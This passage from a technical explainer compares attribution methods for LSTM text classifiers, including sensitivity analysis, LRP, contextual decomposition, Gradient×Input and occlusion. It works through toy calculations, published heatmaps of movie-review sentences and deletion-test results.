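The forget gate, the input gate and the new content each apply a sigmoid or tanh to a sum of up to four terms: the current word, the β and γ parts of the previous hidden state, and a bias. These functions are nonlinear, so CD divides their output among the terms by adding the terms one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders. For tanh(1 + 2), which is about 0.995, the term 1 adds 0.762 if it comes first and 0.031 if it comes second, so it gets the average, about 0.40. The term 2 gets about 0.60. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first.

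**Multiplying out the products.** Suppose that the input gate is 0.3 from the phrase plus 0.2 from the rest, and the new content is 0.5 from the phrase minus 0.4 from the rest. The product of the two is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Multiplied out, it has four terms:

- phrase × phrase: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- phrase × rest: 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12
- rest × phrase: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10
- rest × rest: 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08

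Only the 0.15 goes to β. The other terms add up to −0.10 and go to γ. A term that combines the phrase with a bias also goes to β, while a product of two biases goes to γ. CD splits the product of the forget gate and the old memory in the same way, then adds the results to get the two parts of the new memory.

To get the hidden state, CD splits the tanh of the new memory between its two parts by the same averaging, then multiplies both results by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the gate as well did not improve the results.

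After the last word, multiplying β by the final layer's weights for the target class gives the phrase's relevance, and multiplying γ by the same weights gives the contribution of the rest. These two values, plus any bias in the final layer, add up exactly to the prediction score.

CD's scores for one phrase and for the rest of the sentence add up exactly to the prediction score. Scoring every word takes a separate run for each, though, and the resulting word scores need not add up to the prediction score. In the multiplication above, suppose the phrase is one word and the rest is another. The two words get 0.15 and −0.08 in their own runs, which add up to 0.07 instead of 0.05. The missing −0.02 is their interaction, which each run counts as part of the rest. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) accordingly describes CD's account of a word's effect on the prediction as an approximation.

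Leaving the interaction out of the scores for single words lets Murdoch and colleagues measure it separately. They score "not good" as a phrase, which includes the interaction between the two words, and subtract the separate scores of "not" and "good". The difference measures how the words act together. LRP does not produce this number because it has already distributed the effect of the combination between the words.

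### Occlusion, totals and costs

Occlusion is not a decomposition method, but researchers often compare it with the others. It blanks out a word by setting its embedding to zero, runs the network again, and takes the drop in the score as the word's relevance:

R_word = f_c(x) − f_c(x without the word)

Blanking out "mess" in the toy example raises the score from −0.1 to 2.1, so occlusion gives the word a relevance of −2.2. Occlusion agrees with LRP and Gradient×Input in a linear model, because a word's contribution does not depend on the other words. A common variant uses the drop in the class's probability instead of the drop in its score.

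Occlusion scores don't add up to a fixed total. In the small network with the score 4 × s × g = 4, blanking out either input brings the score to zero, so each gets 4. If the score were the larger of two equal inputs, blanking out one would change nothing, so each would get 0. Occlusion scores also depend on how much of the input is removed at a time. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that only the bigger squares highlighted the main subject.

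The table follows the comparison by Arras, Osman and colleagues, except that it separates the two totals for CD. It also gives the approximate number of word-steps needed to score every word in a sentence of T words. A word-step is the processing of one word in one pass.

| Method | What the scores add up to | Cost | For 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Squared length of the gradient | 2 × T | 40 |
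| Gradient×Input | Gradient times input, summed; equals the prediction score only in special cases | 2 × T | 40 |
| LRP | Prediction score, minus what biases and the stabiliser absorb | 2 × T | 40 |
| CD | Prediction score for one phrase plus the rest; no fixed total for separate words | T² | 400 |
| Occlusion | No fixed total | T² | 400 |

Gradient×Input and LRP take the same amount of computation as SA. CD, like occlusion, needs a separate forward pass for every word, and each pass takes longer for longer sentences. The difference hardly matters for a single movie review, but Ancona and colleagues mention occlusion-type methods that take hours for one image.

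The methods also differ in which networks they can explain. Occlusion needs only the network's output, so it works even where there are no derivatives. LRP needs a rule for every type of layer. CD was at first limited to LSTMs. Other researchers extended it to convolutional networks, but Arras, Osman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was not yet clear how to apply it to recurrent networks other than LSTMs.

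## What do the two methods highlight in the same sentences?

Arras and colleagues (2017) applied sensitivity analysis (SA) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the same LSTM and printed both heatmaps for 21 test sentences, 18 very negative and three very positive. The target was always the true class, so the heatmap of a very negative sentence shows relevance for "very negative" even if the classifier predicted another class. LRP's heatmaps contain both red (positive) and blue (negative) words, while SA's are all red.

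The researchers picked these sentences from a test set of 2,210 and describe them only as examples. The heatmaps can therefore show how the methods differ, but not how often. Three of the four researchers had helped invent LRP, as co-authors of the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues. Readers can try other sentences with the researchers' code, *lrp for lstm*, which includes the trained classifier, all the test sentences and a notebook that runs SA, LRP and Gradient×Input.

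### Praise in a bad review, criticism in a good one

Sentence 5 is "it's neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". The classifier correctly called it very negative. SA gave "thrilling" a comparatively high relevance for that class, shown in red, while LRP coloured both "romantic" and "thrilling" blue. According to LRP, these two words lowered the score for "very negative", and the classifier reached the right answer despite them. SA's red means that a small shift in the embedding of "thrilling" would change the score a lot, up or down. It does not show that the word made the review very negative.

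In sentence 6, "the master of disaster - it's a piece of dreck disguised as comedy", SA gave high relevance to "master", and LRP marked "disaster" in red. This example is weaker evidence against SA than the "thrilling" example. Arras and colleagues count "master" as praise, but the phrase is mocking, and a person might well underline "master" as part of the insult.

Sentence 19, "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", has the opposite sentiment, and the classifier correctly called it very positive. SA highlighted "difficult", while LRP coloured "worthy" red and "difficult" blue. LRP's colours match the usual sentiment of the two words, but here "difficult" describes the genre and makes the film's achievement sound greater, so many people would not count it against the film. If the LRP heatmap is faithful, the classifier treated "difficult" as negative regardless of what it described.

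SA also highlights fitting words. In sentence 8, about a film "so tedious that it is impossible to care", it marked "tedious" and "impossible". But it gave them the same colour as "thrilling" in sentence 5. LRP coloured "waste", "horrible" and "repetitive" red for "very negative", and "funny" and "suspenseful" blue.

### True class or predicted class?

The classifier got 12 of the 21 sentences right. In six of the other nine it chose "negative" instead of "very negative", which is a near miss. The remaining three ended up on the wrong side altogether:

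| No. | Sentence | True class | Predicted class | Blue in the LRP heatmap for the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | ecks this one off your must-see list | very negative | very positive | must-see list |
| 17 | these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future | very negative | positive | remember, future |
| 21 | it never fails to engage us | very positive | very negative | fails |

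In sentence 11, "ecks" is a pun on the letter X, as in crossing something out. SA gave "must-see" a high relevance for "very negative", which suggests the opposite of what LRP found. The words LRP marks in blue lowered the score of the correct class, and Arras and colleagues found no such information in the SA heatmaps for these sentences.

For the nine misclassified sentences, the published heatmaps explain the score of the correct class. This helps someone who knows the right answer and wonders why the classifier missed it, but it does not explain the sentiment that the classifier predicted. The network computes each of the five scores with its own set of weights, so a word that lowers the "very negative" score need not raise the "very positive" score.

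Changing the target class also affects the two methods differently. Suppose the toy classifier used earlier also has a score for "negative", equal to its score for "positive" with the opposite sign. LRP gives "thrilling" a relevance of 2.0 for "positive" and −2.0 for "negative". SA gives it 5 for both, because squaring removes the sign. The LSTM's class scores are not exact opposites, so its SA heatmaps can change with the target class, but the colour of a word still doesn't show which class the word supports.

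Two years later, Arras, Osman and colleagues made new LRP heatmaps of sentences 11 and 21, this time using the predicted class as the target, as they recommend. In another experiment in the same paper, which combined word embeddings into sentence representations, they still used the true class because the classifier's five-class accuracy was low. They added that a practical application would use the predicted class.

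Both targets highlight "fails" in sentence 21, the earlier example of a heatmap that looks wrong. The classifier also rated "fails to engage us" very negative, so adding "never" did not change its prediction.

For sentence 11, Arras, Osman and colleagues tried different words before "must-see". The classifier rated "a must-see film" very positive and "neither a must-see film" very negative, but it missed the negation in "never a must-see film", which it also rated very positive. The researchers suggest that the classifier may be biased towards the kinds of constructions in its training data.

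### The sign of "not" depends on what follows

LRP did not give negations a fixed sign. For the target "very negative", Arras and colleagues (2017) list six cases:

| Sentence | Negation | Later word | LRP relevance of the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n't | waste | negative |
| 3 | not | horrible | negative |
| 12 | n't | worth | positive |
| 14 | n't | surprises | positive |
| 16 | n't | funny | positive |
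| 18 | n't | good | positive |

The negation added to the score for "very negative" when it came before a positive word such as "funny", and reduced that score when it came before a negative word such as "horrible", as one would expect from a classifier that has learned something about negation. SA would colour the negation red in both cases, so it cannot show this difference.

The embedding of "n't" is the same in every sentence, so the change of sign must come from the other words. One half of the bidirectional network reads the sentence backwards and has already processed "funny" when it reaches "n't". The other half reads "n't" first, but the information it stores about the word then passes through the calculations for "funny", and LRP sends relevance back along the same path.

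These are only six cases from hand-picked sentences, but Arras, Osman and colleagues later studied the pattern more systematically, using short phrases instead of reviews. They combined the 50 words that the classifier scored as most positive with eight negations that it classified as neutral on their own. The classifier classified 60% of the resulting phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. The researchers then kept only the negations that had produced a negative phrase at least 40% of the time, and averaged the LRP relevances over the phrases classified as negative.

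They did much the same with amplifiers, words such as "very" that strengthen the next word. The table gives the average relevances for the predicted class, with "not", "very", "good" and "bad" each standing for a group of words.

| Type of phrase | Target class | Negation | Amplifier | Sentiment word | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | 2.5 | – | −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | – | 1.1 | 4.5 | 347 |
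| very bad | very negative | – | 0.8 | 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | 2.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 1,745 |

In "not good", "not" supports "negative" and "good" opposes it, as in the 2017 heatmaps. The amplifier "very" has the same sign as the word it strengthens, so it supports "very positive" in "very good" but counts slightly against "negative" in "not very good".

Because of how the researchers selected the phrases, these averages cover only cases where the classifier handled the negation or amplifier as expected. The negations that passed the selection for "not good" were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", but not "not" or "n't", the words in the 2017 examples.

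The researchers also left negated negative words out of the averages, because negating a negative word almost never moved the classifier out of the negative classes. The claim that a negation gets negative relevance before a negative word therefore depends on sentences 1 and 3. It may still be right, since a negation can lower the score for "very negative" without changing the predicted class.

### The most and least relevant words in the whole test set

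Arras and colleagues (2017) also made a comparison that doesn't depend on their choice of sentences. They ran both methods on all 2,210 test sentences with "very positive" as the target, whatever the true class, and ranked the words by relevance. The table lists the ten words at each end in alphabetical order:

| Ranking | Ten words |
|---|---|
| SA, highest | broken-down, disorienting, execution, insight, lackadaisical, milestone, mournfully, soldier, unreality, wall |
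| SA, lowest | a, all, ca, do, in, into, of, 's, that, what |
| LRP, highest | charm, confidence, excellent, funnier, gorgeous, honest, perfectly, polished, screen, wall |
| LRP, lowest | forgettable, lacking, little, nonsense, n't, overblown, predictable, shame, trying, wrong |

("Ca" is the first half of "can't", which the dataset splits into "ca" and "n't".)

Most of SA's highest-ranked words have a strong meaning, but not always a positive one. "Milestone" and "insight" would suit a very positive review, while "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" would better suit a bad one. Eight of LRP's top ten words are favourable, and the exceptions are "screen" and "wall".

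The two methods differ just as much at the bottom of their rankings. LRP's lowest-ranked words are mostly criticisms, because their relevance is negative, meaning that they counted against "very positive". SA's lowest relevances are close to zero and belong to stop words, common words such as "of" and "in" that carry little meaning. A user looking for the words that opposed a prediction would not find them at the bottom of an SA ranking. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a deletion test, and they refer back to these lists when they interpret it.

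The lists also have weaknesses. They contain only 40 entries from a large vocabulary, for one of the five classes. The heatmaps rescale the relevances within each sentence, but the lists seem to rank the raw values. The length of the gradient varies from sentence to sentence, so a word may top SA's list partly because it appeared in a sentence whose score was unusually sensitive. The classifier may also cause some of the oddities. "Wall" is in the top ten of both methods, which would make sense if the network had learned to react strongly to it.

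Readers judge both the lists and the heatmaps by their own idea of which words are positive, so by themselves these are evidence only about how plausible the explanations seem. Arras and colleagues caution that an explanation can only be as good as the network it explains, and that a more carefully tuned classifier might give better explanations.

### Where in the sentence the relevance falls

The researchers also compared which parts of the sentences received the most relevance. They divided each of the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words into ten equal parts and summed the relevance in each, using absolute values for LRP so that positive and negative relevances would not cancel out.

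Arras and colleagues report for SA and LRP together that most of the relevance fell in the second half of the sentence for every target class except "neutral". This is probably not just because each network favours the words it processed last, since the network that reads backwards finishes at the beginning of the sentence. For "neutral", the relevance did gather at each network's last steps, which made the distribution almost symmetrical. The researchers suspect that the other four classes differ because reviewers tend to begin a long sentence with the film's subject or genre and save their verdict for the end.

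## Why does sensitivity analysis highlight words that do not express the predicted sentiment?

For the target "very positive", sensitivity analysis (SA) ranked "milestone" and "mournfully" among the ten most relevant words in the test set, and "of" and "in" among the ten least relevant. The toy example "a thrilling mess" needs only one addition to give the same pattern. It is also small enough that we can change one part of the formula at a time to see which is responsible.

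### "A thrilling mess" with gates

The toy classifier's score for "positive" was twice the first number of each word's embedding minus the second, added up over the words. "A" contributed 0.1, "thrilling" 2.0 and "mess" −2.2, while SA gave each word a relevance of 5. Now suppose that the classifier multiplies each contribution by a gate, as an LSTM does. The gate is always 0.1 for "a" and 0.9 for the other two words, so the score is

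0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.9 × (−2.2) = −0.17

The gates also multiply the derivatives, which were previously 2 and −1 for every word. The last column uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) without a stabiliser, with the rule that gives all the relevance to the signal.

| Word | Gate | Derivatives | SA | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| thrilling | 0.9 | 1.8, −0.9 | 4.05 | 1.8 |
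| mess | 0.9 | 1.8, −0.9 | 4.05 | −1.98 |

SA ranks both the praise ("thrilling") and the criticism ("mess") at the top and the stop word ("a") at the bottom. LRP ranks "thrilling" at the top, "a" in the middle and "mess" at the bottom. Arras and colleagues (2017) found the same two patterns in their lists of the most and least relevant words.

In this example, SA's relevance is 5 times the square of the gate, whatever the word, so even a word that adds nothing to the score can rank high. If "soldier" had the embedding (0.2, 0.4), its contribution would be 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, but with a gate of 0.9, SA would give it a relevance of 4.05, while LRP would give it 0. Something similar may explain how "soldier" got into SA's top ten for "very positive". It does not explain "wall", which was also in LRP's top ten.

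The gate values in this example are invented, so it only shows how the pattern could arise in the LSTM. Holding them fixed also favours LRP, because LRP's rule for LSTMs treats gates as constants.

### Would keeping the sign be enough?

"Thrilling" and "mess" differ only in their embeddings, which the SA formula leaves out. Their derivatives are identical even before SA squares them, so removing the squaring, which makes every relevance positive, would not distinguish the two words.

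The next table adds the sign and the word's own value separately:

| Formula | Keeps the sign | Includes the value | a | thrilling | mess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared derivatives, summed (SA) | no | no | 0.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Derivatives, summed | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Absolute value of Gradient×Input | no | yes | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Gradient×Input | yes | yes | 0.01 | 1.8 | −1.98 |

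Only the formula with both the sign and the value separates the praise from the criticism. That formula gives the same scores as LRP because the gates are fixed.

Summing the derivatives with their signs is also unreliable because the sign of each number in an embedding is arbitrary. Suppose we reverse the sign of the second number in every embedding and change the classifier's weight for it from −1 to 1. Every sentence still gets the same score, but the sum for "thrilling" changes from 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 to 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. Reversing the first number and its weight instead gives −1.8 − 0.9 = −2.7. The sum can be positive or negative for classifiers that give identical scores, so it cannot show whether a word supports "positive". Neither SA nor Gradient×Input changes when the signs are reversed.

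In the iris study by Baehrens and colleagues, the signed derivatives had a clear meaning because each input was a measurement, such as petal length. But nobody knows what a higher value in the 17th dimension of a word embedding means, and summing the derivatives over all 60 dimensions estimates how the output would change if every dimension rose by the same small amount.

A meaningful sign therefore seems to require the word's value as well. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, a theoretical paper from 2025, also suggests this. It considers methods that satisfy the common requirements of completeness (the scores add up to the output being explained), sensitivity and linearity. It proves that for a smooth model every such method equals Gradient×Input plus a remainder, which vanishes if the model is linear. The paper also warns that other methods may then share the weaknesses of Gradient×Input,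 such as its tendency to behave like an edge detector on images.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested the two kinds of score on five networks they had trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. They shuffled sentences from the test reviews, joined them ten at a time and had each network classify the mixture. An explanation method scored a hit if the word it rated most relevant to the predicted class came from a review with that label.

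Choosing a word at random gave a hit 66% to 70% of the time, depending on the network. The length of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis, did no better, at 61% to 70%. Gradient×Input reached 77% to 88%. For the LSTM, random choice scored 70%, the gradient's length 67% and Gradient×Input 81%.

These hit rates are only a rough measure, because a positive review may contain a negative sentence. This affects every method, though, and Poerner and colleagues argue that comparisons between them remain valid. They assume that the gradient's length scored badly because it cannot distinguish relevance for a class from relevance against it. But Gradient×Input restores both the sign and the input's value, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one helps.

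The gradient's length did better relative to chance on another five networks, which sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, scoring 25% to 79% compared with about 20% for random choice. This fits the toy example, because with two classes, a strong word that does not support the predicted class usually supports the other one. A method that finds strong words of both kinds can therefore easily score near chance. With 20 topics, just finding words that affect the predicted topic's score seems to help somewhat.

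Including the value but dropping the sign would not be enough either, because "thrilling" and "mess" would get similar scores (1.8 and 1.98) despite expressing opposite sentiments. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) found a similar problem in image classifiers. It trained 30 models for which an object's colour had the same effect in one setting. In another setting, the effect stayed the same, disappeared or reversed, depending on the model. The size of a model's response to the colour was almost uncorrelated with how often its predicted labels swapped (−0.04), while a measure that recorded responses opposite to the final effect had a correlation of 0.96. The experiment compared outputs for pairs of images and did not use squared derivatives, but in both cases discarding the sign removes the information about direction.

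### When the gate depends on the word

An LSTM computes its gates partly from the current word, so changing an embedding number changes both the signal and the gate. If g is the gate and s is the word's contribution before gating, the product rule gives

∂(g × s)/∂x = g × ∂s/∂x + s × ∂g/∂x

The last term contains s, so the derivative depends on the word's own value. Suppose the three gates still have the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, but each gate also rises at a rate of 0.5 with the first number of its word's embedding. For "thrilling", the derivative with respect to that number is 0.9 × 2 + 2.0 × 0.5 = 2.8. For "mess", it is 0.9 × 2 − 2.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The derivatives for the second number stay at −0.9, so the SA scores are 8.65 for "thrilling" and 1.30 for "mess".

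This apparent improvement depends on whether the gate rises or falls. If each gate falls at a rate of 0.5 instead, "thrilling" gets 1.45 and "mess" gets 9.22. SA would then rank "mess" as the most relevant word for "positive", although the classifier's output for the sentence is still −0.17 and "mess" still contributes −1.98 to it.

The rising gates also change the Gradient×Input scores, to about 0.02 for "a", 2.70 for "thrilling" and −1.10 for "mess". The signs are right, but the scores add up to about 1.6, and the prediction score they should explain is negative.

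LRP still gives 0.01, 1.8 and −1.98 in both cases, because its rule assigns no relevance to the gates. The total stays correct, but LRP misses any effect the word has through its gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained to add or subtract two numbers. LRP recovered the numbers well when the LSTM had a single memory cell, but its results got worse with more cells. The researchers suggest that the larger networks may have used their gates to store the numbers.

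### Explaining a value and explaining its variation

SA's formula is a sensible one for a different purpose. Suppose that every number in a word's embedding shifts slightly at random, independently of the others and as often up as down. The expected squared change in the score is then approximately

variance of the shifts × the word's SA relevance

If the shifts have a typical size of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01), the score in the example with fixed gates typically changes by about 0.2 when "mess" shifts and by about 0.02 when "a" does. SA therefore measures how much the output would change if the input were slightly different.

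*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of measures that take the squared derivative over the entire range of possible inputs. Researchers use them to screen the inputs of environmental models and to study uncertainty in geophysical simulations. Squaring makes sense in these uses because a measurement may be too high or too low, and either error matters. But a reader who asks why a classifier called a film review positive takes the words as given, not as uncertain measurements.

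Montavon and colleagues drew this distinction with their car detector. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a more concrete example, a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. SA highlights the flowers because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and probably raise the "rooster" score. The network's prediction is actually based on the bird's red comb and wattle, and the flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

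Sensitivity analysis (SA) can highlight words that oppose the predicted class because changing them is a good way to raise the class score. "Mess", for example, lowers the score for "positive". In a newsgroup post that a network classified as medical, Samek and colleagues found that both SA and LRP highlighted "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". LRP also marked "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against a medical topic, while SA did not distinguish the two groups.

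Arras and colleagues (2016) likewise attribute the difference in quality between the methods to their different objectives. On this view, leaving out the sign and the word's value is a mistake only when someone presents the result as an explanation of what made the prediction positive.

Dividing the score among the inputs does not show what would happen if the inputs changed. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) illustrates this with the model x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, −1). Standard attribution methods assign 1 to each input, which adds up to the output of 2. But raising both inputs by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the equal attributions do not show how to increase it.

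Disagreement between methods need not mean that one of them has failed. *Null importance* (2026) compares several methods on handwritten digits and finds that they can differ because they define an irrelevant pixel differently. Gradient-based methods use a functional definition, while methods based on Shapley values, which average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, use a causal one.

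### Steep directions and real words

SA may mislead even someone who wants to know which word to change. A writer can only replace one word with another, and the embeddings of real words are isolated points, so there may be no word in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

A fourth word, "muddle", has the embedding (−0.9, 0.4), close to that of "mess" at (−0.8, 0.6), and its contribution before gating is also −2.2. With the gate fixed at 0.9, replacing "mess" with "muddle" leaves the score unchanged. Moving the embedding the same distance in the steepest direction would raise the score by 0.45. If all the plausible replacements were like "muddle", SA would give "mess" a high relevance even though none of them changed the score.

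A step from one word to another is less likely to follow the steepest direction in 60 dimensions than in two. If the step pointed in a random direction, its component along the gradient would typically be only about 13% of its length (1 divided by the square root of 60). But real embeddings are not random, and training may well place words of opposite sentiment along directions to which the classifier is sensitive. In the toy example, the step from "mess" to "thrilling" happens to be almost exactly in the steepest direction. It is also a long step, and in a real network a derivative may be of little use for predicting the effect of a change that large.

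Gradients can help find real edits. An attack called HotFlip uses them to find a few character or word changes that flip a classifier's prediction. The gap between small shifts and real words is therefore a reason to doubt some of SA's high scores, but we can't tell how many from the arithmetic alone. We also don't need this gap to explain why "thrilling" and "mess" tie.

### Could the heatmap be right?

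An odd word may be highlighted because the classifier really does rely on it, rather than because the method is at fault. Poerner and colleagues give an example from a collection of newsgroup posts. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could easily learn it as a sign of that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant and a human annotator did not, but the LRP heatmap probably reflects the network's behavior more faithfully.

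Models can rely on words that seem uninformative to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the network's prediction stayed the same. One network had correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage of text. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

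Feng and colleagues did this for three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, to an average of between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People could no longer do the tasks well. Their score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, although their score on pairs of unrelated sentences barely changed. When shown the shortened inputs next to randomly shortened ones, people chose between them almost evenly.

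The researchers attribute the problem to the networks rather than the explanations. The networks were not trained to have low confidence on nonsensical input, so their confidence stays high when a crucial word is removed. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was ranked the least important word and removed first. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the network's answer did not change. A heatmap that left "Broncos" unmarked would have accurately reflected the network's behavior.

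To test their diagnosis, Feng and colleagues trained the networks further to be less certain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The shortened questions about passages grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52. One question that had been shortened to "Did" was now shortened to "spend Astor money on ?". The method for choosing words stayed the same, so the change in the network must have made the remaining words more sensible. Further training on randomly shortened inputs did not bring this improvement.

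These results don't transfer directly to SA. The experiment scored words by Gradient×Input, applied to the predicted class's probability, and removed the low-scoring words instead of examining the high-scoring ones. The researchers report similar results on sentiment analysis but give no figures. Also, although the word "did" was enough to keep the answer, the network may have relied on other words in the full question. A word's importance can shift abruptly as other words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed.

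### How to tell the two apart

Applying different explanation methods to the same model can help separate a bad explanation from an odd model. In the 2017 heatmaps for the target class "very negative", SA marked "thrilling" as relevant, while LRP marked it as evidence against the class. SA's red highlighting therefore does not by itself show that the classifier treated the word as negative. But the comparison does not prove that LRP was right. The classifier might have learned that "as thrilling as it should be" is a complaint, and LRP might have missed this because the effect passed through a gate.

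Another way to tell whether the model or SA is at fault is to keep the method and change the model, as Feng and colleagues did with their extra training. If SA stops highlighting the odd words when the model improves, the model was at least part of the problem. If SA still mixes praise and criticism in a classifier that clearly handles both well, SA is at fault. This is true of the toy classifier, which always treats "thrilling" as positive and "mess" as negative, yet SA gives both words the same relevance.

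The most direct way to check a particular word's effect is to change the word and see how the score changes. With fixed gates, blanking out "thrilling" in the toy sentence lowers the score for "positive" from −0.17 to −1.97, and blanking out "mess" raises it to 1.81. The changes are similar in size, which agrees with SA, but opposite in direction, which SA cannot show. In the real sentence, if the classifier used "thrilling" as evidence for "very negative", blanking it out should lower that class's score. If the score rises instead, the word was lowering it.

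Blanking out a word leaves an unusual sentence, and the Tesla question shows how strangely networks can behave on such sentences. So it is worth also replacing the word with ordinary alternatives and repeating the check over many sentences.

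## Do the highlighted words actually drive the prediction?

Blanking out a word checks one highlight in one heatmap. To check a whole method, researchers use the deletion test. They remove words from many texts in order of relevance score, run the classifier again and measure how much its accuracy changes. If the scores reflect what the classifier relied on, removing words in this order should change accuracy more than removing them at random. The test measures faithfulness rather than plausibility, because nobody has to judge whether the highlighted words look right.

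The test comes in two versions, both with the true class as the target:

- Most relevant first: the researchers take texts that the classifier got right and remove the words with the highest relevance. Accuracy starts at 100% and should fall quickly.
- Least relevant first: they take texts that the classifier got wrong and remove the words with the lowest relevance. Accuracy starts at 0% and should rise quickly, because these words should be the ones that opposed the true class.

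We can run the toy sentence "a thrilling mess" through both versions. With fixed gates, its score for "positive" was −0.17. If the classifier labels a sentence "positive" when this score is above zero and "negative" otherwise, it labels this one "negative".

If the true class is "positive", the classifier is wrong, and the least relevant word is removed first. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), that word is "mess", and removing it raises the score to 1.81, which corrects the prediction. For sensitivity analysis (SA), the word is "a", and removing it leaves the score at −0.18. A random choice would pick "mess" one time in three, so SA does worse than chance here.

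If the true class is "negative", the classifier is right, so the most relevant word is removed first. LRP again picks "mess", and removing it changes the answer. SA ranks "thrilling" and "mess" equally, so it picks "mess" half the time, which is better than the one time in three expected from choosing at random.

### Newsgroup posts and movie reviews

Arras and colleagues proposed the deletion test for text classifiers in 2016. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which slides filters over two neighbouring words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response. It sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection by topic and got 80.19% of the test posts right. They ran the deletion test on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero, and averaged the results of random deletion over ten runs.

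Deleting the most relevant words first lowered accuracy significantly faster when SA ranked the words than when they were deleted at random, and faster still when LRP ranked them. Deleting the least relevant words first raised accuracy under LRP's ranking, while under SA's it had less effect than random deletion.

The following year, Arras and colleagues repeated the test on the movie-review LSTM, deleting up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. Deleting words by their LRP scores again had the largest effect in both versions of the test, and SA again did worse than random deletion when the least relevant words were deleted first. A variant of LRP that conserves relevance exactly, by also redistributing the biases' share, did slightly worse than the default.

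Both of these experiments compared SA only with LRP. In 2019, Arras, Osman and colleagues tested more methods on the same 1,849 sentences, removing up to three words from each. This time they cut the words out and joined up the rest of the sentence. They summarised each method's effect on accuracy in one number:

scaled effect = 100 × (method − random) / (occlusion − random)

Each term is a change in accuracy. If random removal lowered accuracy by 10 points, occlusion by 40 and some method by 25, that method would score 50. A negative score means the method changed accuracy less than random removal did. Occlusion here measures the drop in the true class's probability.

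| Method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0 | 0 |
| SA | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition (CD) | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value rule | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half-and-half rule | −3 | 3 |
| Occlusion, drop in score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, drop in probability | 100 | 100 |

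SA finds some influential words, but when the most relevant words are removed first, it improves on random removal by only about a third as much as occlusion does. The gap between CD and LRP in that column means little, since the paper reports standard deviations of up to 16 points there, compared with up to 5 in the other column. SA beats three of the four LRP variants in this column. Those three differ from the successful variant only in how they divide relevance between a gate and its signal.

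A deletion test by Ancona and colleagues, on an LSTM with two sentiment classes, produced a different ranking. According to Poerner and colleagues, occlusion and Gradient×Input tied for first, while LRP and the sum of absolute derivatives did worse. But the test used a version of LRP with ordinary backpropagation through the gates, which Arras, Osman and colleagues reject. The test doesn't support SA either, because one of the weaker methods, the sum of absolute derivatives, is closely related to SA.

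### Why SA does worse than random removal

As the word lists showed, SA ranks stop words such as "of" lowest, not words that oppose the class. Removing three stop words from a misclassified sentence rarely corrects the answer. Random removal does better because it sometimes removes a word that opposed the true class.

The toy sentence shows the same pattern. On the table's scale, SA would score 25 with the most relevant word first and −50 with the least relevant first, compared with 35 and −18 in the experiment.

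Judging SA by the negative number is arguably unfair, because its formula was never designed to find opposing words. The 35 is the more serious result, because people use SA to find the words that matter most.

The column for the least relevant words is also a harder test for every method that explains a class's score. To correct a misclassified sentence, the true class must score higher than the predicted class, so removing a word that supports the predicted class also helps. The true class's probability reflects the effect of such words because it depends on the scores of all five classes. Even occlusion reaches only 50 when it uses the drop in score instead of the drop in probability, so LRP's 49 is better than it looks.

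### Sentences with missing words

The deletion test assumes that accuracy changes because the classifier has lost information. But a sentence with three words missing is also unlike normal writing, and the classifier may react to that instead.

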